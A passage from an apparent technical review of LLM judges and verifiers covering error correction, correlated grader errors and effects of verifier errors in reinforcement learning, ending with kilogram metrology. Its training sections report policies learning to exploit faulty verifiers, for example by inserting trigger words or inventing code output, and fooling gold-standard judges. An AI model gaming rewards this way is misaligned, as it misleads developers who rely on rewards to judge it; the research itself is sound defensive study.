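In biology, the grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction therefore gave the wrong model a large lead, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Across two graders and two labelling budgets, three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology missed the true value. These estimates may have shared an unlucky draw of labelled questions, so the misses are weaker evidence against PPI++ than three independent misses would be.

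Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't make that safe: in mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still failed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the grader's error rates in the estimation itself and can let them vary between kinds of output.

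Leaving the verdicts uncorrected is no safer. In the PPI example, the grader's pass rate of 62% on 10,000 answers has a 95% interval of about 61% to 63%, far from the experts' 54%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that statistical tests on raw scores produce too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement between graders and people, the risk of a false discovery is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent grader's scores have little random variation, so a small bias is more likely to be statistically significant and be mistaken for a real difference.

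### How many labels a grader can save

The PPI++ estimate in the example is about as precise as one from 350 expert labels, although the experts supplied only 200. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how large this gain can be. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones, then no unbiased estimate can do better than multiply the number of labels by

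1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so the multiplier can't exceed 1.8 however many unlabelled answers the grader marks. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. These thresholds correspond to multipliers of 1.67 and 1.25.

The main result is that if a grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without a grader still needs at least 500 with such a grader.

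Graders with the same accuracy can save different numbers of labels. If a model is right 90% of the time and a grader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the grader makes 100 mistakes. If all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers, it rejects 200 answers, of which only half are wrong, and the multiplier is 1.8. If its mistakes are split evenly between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, the multiplier is about 1.25. A grader that accepts everything is just as accurate but saves no labels.

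The proof assumes that the true scores and the grader's verdicts are yes or no, that the experts label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also treats the grader as a black box and does not use the questions' content. For graders that give a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI.

The comparison of accuracies also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, the grader can be more accurate than the model, which raises the limit. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by up to 4. Using categories to choose which answers to label can also help, but in experiments by Dorner and colleagues, combining this with a grader rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without one.

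In the main experiments, on general-knowledge questions and chat comparisons, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities also raised it slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B. The graders date from 2024, but the limit depends on how accurate the grader is relative to the model it grades, so it still applies when a newer grader marks an equally new model.

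Uncorrected verdicts from a weaker grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the grader gets right, plus some that the grader gets wrong. The grader marks each extra correct answer as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### Estimating error rates with no trusted labels

Without trusted labels, a developer can still learn something about graders' errors from how often the graders agree. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing the correct verdicts. They used a latent-class model, which treats the correct verdict on each item as a hidden category, and estimated the error rates that best explain the observed verdicts.

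The calculation can start from the majority verdicts as provisional labels. It uses these to estimate each grader's error rates, then uses the error rates to work out how likely each answer is to be correct, and repeats the two steps until the figures settle. An accurate grader ends up with more influence than a poor one. Suppose half of all answers are correct, grader A is right 95% of the time, and graders B and C are right 60% of the time, whichever kind of answer they judge. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the odds that it is correct are

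(0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² = 8.4 to 1,

a probability of 89%, although the majority rejected it.

In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed when two tests are enough to estimate error rates without trusted labels. Two graders judging one set of answers can produce four combinations of verdicts: both accept, both reject, only the first accepts, or only the second accepts. The four shares add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of correct answers), so the problem has no unique solution. A second set of answers adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, its own share of correct answers, which makes six of each and allows the equations to be solved.

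The solution requires the two sets to have different shares of correct answers and each grader to have the same error rates on both. Fiedler's biology results show that a grader's error rates can differ greatly between the sets when they come from different models. The developer must also assume that the graders are better than chance, because the figures would otherwise fit equally well with "correct" and "wrong" swapped.

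The model also assumes that the graders' errors are independent given the truth. This means that grader A is equally likely to accept a wrong answer whether or not grader B accepts it. For example, if two graders each accept 20% of wrong answers, both would accept the same wrong answer 4% of the time.

The table shows what happens if they both accept 12% instead. Each grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The model correctly answers 700 of 1,000 easy questions and 300 of 1,000 hard ones.

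| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: both accept / one accepts / both reject | 579 / 222 / 199 | 603 / 174 / 223 |
| Hard questions: both accept / one accepts / both reject | 271 / 278 / 451 | 327 / 166 / 507 |
| Estimated false-positive rate (true value 20%) | 20% | 8.6% |
| Estimated share correct, easy (true value 70%) | 70% | 74% |
| Estimated share correct, hard (true value 30%) | 30% | 40% |

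The shared errors make the graders agree more often, which raises the model's estimates of their accuracy. In the extreme case, both graders accept every correct answer and exactly the same 20% of wrong ones. They never disagree, so the model estimates that both are perfect and that 76% of the easy answers and 44% of the hard ones are correct. The model fits exactly in every case because it has six unknowns and only six observed numbers, which leaves none to test the assumption. Adding graders provides extra numbers that can reveal some shared errors, but if all the graders accept the same wrong answers, they still look perfect.

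### Effective votes

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and language-model graders behave similarly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine graders are worth about two independent ones, a result Gupta and Joshi cite.

The calculation comes from survey sampling. If *k* graders have the same error rate and every pair of them has an error correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (*k* − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore equivalent to

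n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent graders. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the truth. For each pair of models, Kohli recorded which items each got wrong and calculated the correlation. The average was 0.391, so n_eff = 9/4.13, or 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

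The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each model's error rate at each of three difficulty levels but made the errors independent, the majority was right on about 94% of the items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

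Some of the shared errors could come from ambiguous sentences, where the majority label may be no better than the models' answer, but n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, which uses a different kind of question. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies.

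*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. On 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 effective votes, a measure of how much independent information a panel provides. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised this to 3.83, but the larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three models alone. The number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a panel's majority will be.

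They matter more for judging whether a result could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues had ten graders compare preferred with rejected responses on panels of 100 pairs. They tested each result twice, once counting each vote as a separate observation and once counting each pair as one. In 28% of the panels on staying on topic, the difference was significant only when votes were counted separately. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of panels.

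### Aggregation that allows for shared errors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from the other things that graders respond to, such as length. It assumes that a few hidden factors each influence many graders and that few pairs of graders are otherwise related. Under these assumptions, a matrix calculated from the correlations between graders' scores splits into one part for the hidden factors and another for direct links between pairs. The simpler version of CARE treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives more weight to graders whose scores follow it closely. A second version divides the graders into three groups that are independent given the hidden factors, and recovers those factors from how the groups' scores vary together.

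CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets where graders gave numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one of these datasets. A simple average is a fairer baseline for numerical scores, and relative to that, CARE reduced error on the same dataset by about 9%. On six datasets with two-way choices, the simpler version of CARE did worse than a majority vote on three, while the second version beat it on all six. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models as graders, so their results may not apply to panels of a few strong ones.

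CARE did less well in other tests. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared how closely different methods' rankings of summaries, dialogues and translations matched human ratings. With five graders, CARE beat a simple average on all three full datasets, by 0.002 to 0.023 in rank correlation, but did worse than the Dawid–Skene method on each. On samples of 50 items, CARE did slightly worse than the simple average for dialogues, and Dawid–Skene lost most or all of its lead because, on a five-point scale, it has to estimate 25 error rates for every grader. Ahn's own method, which needs only five parameters per grader, came first throughout, though usually by a small margin.

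Kohli concludes that no aggregation method can overcome correlated errors. Dawid–Skene and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation with independent errors, and on the first dataset Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. Kohli didn't test CARE but expects it to face the same limit, because models from the same company are hardly more alike than others. This argument is not decisive, since CARE does not group graders by company. Hossain and colleagues built a procedure that uses 100 human-labelled examples to choose between a majority vote and methods that allow for correlated errors. It chose the majority vote on all eight new datasets.

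The results conflict partly because the studies used different graders and tasks, and partly because CARE's central assumption holds only in some settings. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest hidden factor shared by the graders' scores. If all the graders respond more strongly to confident prose than to correctness, the strongest factor will be confidence, and CARE will report it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this assumption is in doubt.

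## What verifier errors do in training, and why fixed test sets miss them

An audit measures a verifier's error rates on a fixed set of outputs. In training, the same verifier judges a policy that changes in response to its verdicts. Some errors only slow the policy's learning, while others make it lose abilities it already had. The audit's error rates do not reliably show which will happen.

### Random errors shrink the signal

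A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1.

The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of its group. If a share *c* of a large group is correct, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7*c*, and subtracting it leaves

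correct answers: 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.7*c*) = 0.7 × (1 − *c*)

wrong answers: 0.1 − (0.1 + 0.7*c*) = 0.7 × (−*c*).

A perfect verifier would give 1 − *c* and −*c*, so random errors multiply the signal by 0.7, the verifier's J. The false-positive rate cancels out of the comparison because it adds the same 0.1 to every answer's expected reward.

The algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors also change. If a quarter of the answers are correct, this change has little effect, and the gap between correct and wrong answers is 68% of what it would be with a perfect verifier. If only 5% are correct, the gap is 45% of that size, because most of the accepted answers are wrong, which raises the standard deviation. Random errors therefore slow learning most on hard questions.

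Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for *p*, the share of wrong answers. In the simplest case, it changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer. If it is 0, the policy drifts, and if it is below 0, wrong answers take over.

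To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit-test verdicts. Each figure in the table averages five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
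| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Rad and colleagues also predict that every verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and that a smaller J only makes training take longer. The experiment does not establish this, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With that penalty, the theory predicts that a smaller J lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

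Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the policy learned more from the one that made only false negatives. At the start of training, that verifier accepted about 4% of all answers, while the one that made only false positives accepted about 74%. An acceptance that is rare in its group gets a larger weight, which may explain the difference in learning.

Even when errors are random, J alone does not determine whether training succeeds. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, which left J at 0.4.

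### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can try to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − false-positive rate) / J,

which is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single verdict. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

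The correction has no effect if the developer applies it before the group comparison, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the update. Dividing by J also makes the updates erratic when J is small.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. In the same example, an accepted answer gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

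To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small grader. Suppose an answer checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. If TinyV grades 60 of the rejected answers and marks 10 correct, then about 100 of the 600 should be correct. The checker has therefore rejected about 100 of the 500 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 20%. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes.

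When the errors came from a real rule-based checker, this procedure raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Training directly on a grader's verdicts did worse than training on the checker's alone for all four models, and it left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7%, down from 12.6% before training.

The gains were much larger with heavy artificial errors. Cai and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 20% and the false-negative rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. J was positive for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the forward correction, the score reached 31.9%.

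Both corrections assume that a verifier has the same error rate for every answer of a given kind. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. They also found no test of either correction against a false positive that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such errors. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because they needed to know the correct verdict on every answer. They built altered versions of an exact checker and trained two models with each version, for up to 500 steps of 256 answers. The table shows how often the trained models got new sums right. Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

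| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
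| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false negatives also did little lasting harm in most runs, because a policy can learn to avoid them. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

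Systematic false positives did far more damage, and how much depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger word. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound working. This earned full reward whether or not the sum was right, so the reward did little to improve them further. Models trained with "python" began to write code they could not run and made up its output. Each reward for the word also reinforced the invented answer.

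Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average weight that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing it. If one answer in a group of four is correct, a perfect verifier would give that answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has one of −0.58.

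They then trained a separate model on each of about 60 three-word trigger phrases. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau. Phrases with a negative advantage produced a collapse if the policy already used them often, and usually did no harm if it used them rarely. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14). "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and training on it ended at 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and training on it ended at 89% accuracy.

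The danger of a verifier error therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the checker accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python", those answers earned 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The models no longer exploited the word and trained almost normally.

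A verifier with a lower error rate can give a worse training result. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one and narrowed it to accept close answers on only one side. The narrower checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

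These results are consistent with Rad and colleagues' equation, which allows J to change over time. If few of the untrained model's wrong answers contain a trigger, J starts near 1. As the policy learns to use the trigger in every answer, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches 0. Measuring J before training cannot show that this will happen.

The planted errors were simple, but real graders also have exploitable errors. For example, graders can be led to accept empty answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

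### Leaky tests that did little harm

Not every systematic false positive is exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, the set of short programming tasks whose original tests often accept wrong programs. One group of runs used those tests for reward, about three per task, and the other used an extended set of about 105 per task. Both groups used the same model, tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and Zhang preregistered the main comparison.

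The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. After 400 steps, however, the runs trained with the extended tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks than the runs trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any difference under 1.5 points as negligible. The core measurements were similar in two other model families.

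In the first model family, Zhang inspected every rewarded program that failed the extended tests and confirmed bugs in 48% of them. But the share of such programs stayed flat as training went on, even when Zhang doubled its length. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the models were already making.

The result probably differs from that of the "python" experiment because the gaps in MBPP's tests have little in common. An incorrect program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help the policy with the next, whereas the planted keyword worked on every question. Both experiments have limits. Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to find, and Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may be too weak to find a general way around the tests.

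A developer can find such gaps before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The resulting ranking of tasks correlated at 0.80 with the false positives that later earned the policy reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of those false positives. This audit requires a better test set for comparison, and it predicts where the reward will be wrong but not how much damage will follow.

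### Error rates move with the policy

A verifier's error rates can also change when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier, because a better policy makes different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models grade answers from 15 other models without a reference answer. The graders rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers when the model that wrote them was stronger. Gupta and Joshi report that this share fell from 68% to 17%.

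A grader that rejects only 17% of wrong answers has a false-positive rate of 83%, so its J cannot exceed 0.17 even if it accepts every correct answer. Because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, most of the answers the grader accepts may still be right. Precision can therefore be high even when the training signal has almost disappeared.

The pattern held with three sets of grading instructions and with a much larger grader of 235 billion parameters. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models at one moment and did not follow one policy through training, and their graders had no answer key. A grader with a key may lose less of its ability to spot mistakes, since it can compare answers instead of finding the flaw itself.

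Huang and colleagues found that training itself can expose a grader's weaknesses. They used a rule-based checker first and passed the answers it rejected to a small grader, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Adding the grader raised the policy's best average score on mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%, compared with using the checker alone.

They then fine-tuned the same grader to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the checker had rejected, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But in training, the policy learned to exploit the improved grader, and its best score was only 55.6. The reward kept rising after the policy had stopped improving as measured by GPT-4o, which served as the standard. A grader that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning showed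 no sign of exploitation in a similar run.

Medical rubrics provide another example. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak grader increasingly credited responses with meeting criteria that they did not meet. The share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. Some of this growth could occur even with constant error rates, because once a policy has made the easy improvements, fewer real ones remain and false credits make up more of the new credits. But a strong grader showed no such trend, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the weak one.

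Even training with the strong grader did not guarantee better medical answers. When judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had a specification gap, which a more accurate grader cannot close.

### Benchmark accuracy and training results

If a grader's error rates depend on the policy, its benchmark score may be a poor predictor of how well it will work as a source of reward. VerifyBench, the test set by Yan and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the score still has some predictive value. Gupta and Joshi report that graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

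This supports using a benchmark to exclude bad graders, but not to predict results in detail. Half of the responses in the main VerifyBench set are correct, so an accuracy of 81% would mean a J of 0.62. The runs with artificial random errors improved the policy even when J was only 0.3. If the graders' errors had been random and their rates had stayed the same, a J of 0.62 should have been enough to improve the policy. The harm must have come from something that accuracy does not measure, such as errors that the policy could exploit.

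Among better verifiers, accuracy poorly predicts which will train the best policy. Huang and colleagues got a worse policy from the more accurate of two graders. Gupta and Joshi also cite xVerify, a trained grader that is far more accurate than the math-verify library but improved on it by only 0.8 points when used for reward. In another study, a grader that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. These comparisons involve different tasks and few runs, so they do not show how often ranking verifiers by accuracy differs from ranking them by the policies they train.

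Benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher also fail to measure the size of the difference. A model that scores the answers 0.51 and 0.49 passes the item, as does one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but the first model's training signal is 40 times weaker unless the training algorithm rescales it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the signal but magnifies any random variation in the scores by the same factor.

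### A commutability test for verifiers

In clinical laboratory terms, the benchmark items in these failures are not commutable with the policy's outputs. The gold labels can all be correct and the error rates accurate for the benchmark, but those rates do not apply in training if the verifier responds differently to what the policy writes.

A developer could adapt the clinical test by having two verifiers judge a set of benchmark items and a set of fresh outputs from the current policy, then checking whether the verifiers differ by the same amount on both sets. The two sets need the same share of correct answers, where the clinical test needs the same concentration, and the developer would have to estimate that share by labelling a sample. Suppose half of the answers in each set are correct and the verdicts are as follows.

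| | Only verifier A accepts | Only verifier B accepts | A's acceptance rate minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benchmark items | 50 | 30 | 2 points |
| 1,000 fresh policy outputs | 200 | 20 | 18 points |

The counterpart of the clinical d_RM is 2 − 18 = −16 points, with a 95% interval from about −19 to −13. If the developer had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 8 points would be harmless, the whole interval would lie outside the permitted range. The benchmark would then not be commutable for this pair of verifiers, so the developer should not rely on error rates measured with it.

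The comparison doesn't show which verifier is wrong. To find out, the developer could label the 220 policy outputs on which the two disagree, which is much less work than labelling all 1,000. A pass would be weak evidence that the verifiers are sound, because two graders with the same blind spot would keep agreeing as the policy learned to exploit it. A rule-based checker and a language-model grader would make a better pair than two language models.

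The analogy with blood fails because a policy, unlike a blood sample, adapts to the instrument, changing at every training step towards whatever the verifier accepts. A commutable serum should remain so until its composition, the method or the reagents change. When the checker in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues accepted nearly correct answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, or 12,800 answers, which would have made a commutability result from before training out of date.

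The policy also adapts toward answers that the verifier accepts, so it learns to repeat those that are wrongly accepted and avoid those that are wrongly rejected. False negatives therefore tend to fall if they depend on something the policy can change, such as the format. Manufacturers can correct for a non-commutable serum because its bias stays constant, but a correction for an exploitable false positive would be wrong again as soon as the policy changed.

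### Reporting and re-checking

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can judge whether a verifier distorted a training result. The table lists its main items.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and settings, and those of the grader used for the final evaluation | Settings alone can change many verdicts |
| Both error rates (or J) with their uncertainty, measured on answers that the policy itself wrote, once when training starts and again when it ends | Rates on a benchmark may not apply, and they can change |
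| Results of deliberate attempts to fool a grader, and the share of invalid responses | Ordinary outputs may not reveal exploitable errors |
| A trusted score alongside the training reward | A rising reward can hide falling accuracy |
| Several runs, more than one model family, and a comparison with random rewards | A gain may have little to do with the verifier |
| An audit of the answer keys, and the released verdicts and code | Others can look for errors that the developer missed |

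In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and other model families improved little or got worse. Without the comparison with random rewards, a developer could credit a useless verifier with most of the improvement.

Measuring error rates only at the start and end of training could miss when exploitation begins. Checking more often requires many trusted labels if each estimate must be precise. Suppose a developer labels 400 outputs at each check and half of them are wrong. If the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the estimate of that rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Ten such checks require 4,000 trusted labels.

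An alarm needs far fewer labels. Suppose that normally 2% of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong, and the developer inspects 20 accepted answers every 25 steps. An alarm that sounds when three or more of the 20 are wrong would go off by chance in about 0.7% of checks. If the policy has started to exploit the verifier and half of the accepted answers are wrong, the alarm is almost certain to sound. Over 500 steps this takes 400 labels, with about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. To detect a rise in false negatives, the developer would have to inspect rejected answers too.

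A developer with a trusted verifier that is expensive to run can also use it for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on every tenth step, and most of the runs that had plateaued were then only delayed. Preventing collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In a run of 500 steps, that is 12,800 trusted verdicts to prevent a plateau and 64,000 to prevent a collapse. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%.

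All these checks depend on a trusted verdict, and a policy may also learn to fool the source of that verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against graders that reason step by step produced outputs that also fooled the judge used as the gold standard. Inspecting more outputs with the same judge would not have revealed the problem.

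## How physical measurement ends the regress of standards

Every check described so far relies on another result that people already trust. For mass, we can trace that trust upwards link by link. An inspector tests a shop's scale with a 1 kg weight. A calibration laboratory compared that weight with a better one, and a national metrology institute such as NIST compared the laboratory's weight with its own. Until 2019, the institute usually got the value of its weight from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris. The BIPM had made more than 110 platinum-iridium cylinders for itself and 42 member states, and typically calibrated a kilogram with an uncertainty of 5 µg (millionths of a gram) (BIPM, 2018).

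The shopkeeper has little reason to care about the standard at the top of the chain. Suppose the scale is uncertain by 500 mg, the inspector's weight by 15 mg and the laboratory's weight by 1 mg. The combined uncertainty is √(500² + 15² + 1²), or about 500.2 mg, nearly all of it from the scale. The top standard matters to the institutes, which certify weights to within tens of micrograms.

### A mass that could not be wrong

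The top standard for mass was the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a metal cylinder that BIPM kept in a safe. From 1889 to 2019, "one kilogram" meant the mass of this cylinder, so its mass was exactly 1 kg, with no uncertainty, and no measurement could show otherwise.

The metal cylinder still collected dirt. Washing it in 2014 removed 16.8 µg, so the definition needed an agreed washing procedure. BIPM rarely compared the prototype with its official copies, but when it did, the copies seemed to have grown heavier. Wikipedia's *Timeline of International Kilogram Prototypes* puts the divergence at about 50 µg in a century. Some other copies became lighter relative to the prototype, including an American one that lost 41 µg in 110 years. According to EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, no one really knows why the masses diverged.

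A balance shows only the difference between two masses. If a copy is 50 µg heavier than before relative to the prototype, the copy may have gained 50 µg, the prototype may have lost 50 µg, or both may have changed. The masses of the official copies shifted in the same direction relative to the prototype. This could be because the prototype changed, or because the copies, which had been made, stored and washed in similar ways, gained mass together. The definition of the kilogram settled the matter by rule, since it allowed only the copies to change. If the prototype had lost metal, the mass of everything else, as expressed in kilograms, would have increased.

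Agreement lower down the chain could not reveal such a problem. In a comparison of 1 kg steel standards, *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014) found that the national institutes agreed well with one another, although their weighted mean was 9.8 µg below BIPM's value. Many of them had taken their unit from BIPM, so their agreement was little evidence that BIPM's working cylinders still matched the prototype. BIPM compared the cylinders with the prototype between January 2014 and January 2015. The International Committee for Weights and Measures, which supervises BIPM, then had to advise the institutes on the consequences of correcting BIPM's unit (CIPM, 2015).

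### A constant in place of a cylinder

Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by the Planck constant, *h*, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The definition sets *h* to exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kg·m²/s, and the metre and the second are defined separately, so fixing *h* also fixes the kilogram.

The unit of mass is defined by a constant, so an institute needs an experiment to determine the mass of an actual object from that definition. Metrologists call this a realisation, and there are two independent methods for it.

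A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with the force on a coil in a magnetic field. In one phase, a current *I* through the coil holds up the object, so *mg* = *BLI*, where *g* is the local acceleration due to gravity, *B* is the strength of the field and *L* is the length of the wire. The product *BL* is hard to measure directly. In the other phase, the experimenter moves the same coil through the field at a speed *v* and measures the voltage it generates, *U* = *BLv*. Dividing one equation by the other removes *BL*:

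m = UI / (gv).

For example, a coil that generates 1 volt when it moves at 2 mm/s needs a current of about 19.6 milliamperes to hold up 1 kg. The experimenter measures the voltage and the current with two quantum effects that relate electrical units to *h* and the electron's charge. The charge cancels out when the voltage is multiplied by the current (*UI*), so the mass depends on *h*, frequencies, gravity and speed.

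The other method, X-ray crystal density, counts the atoms in a polished sphere of silicon. Silicon atoms form a regular lattice with eight atoms in each cubic cell, so a sphere of volume *V* with cells of side *a* contains

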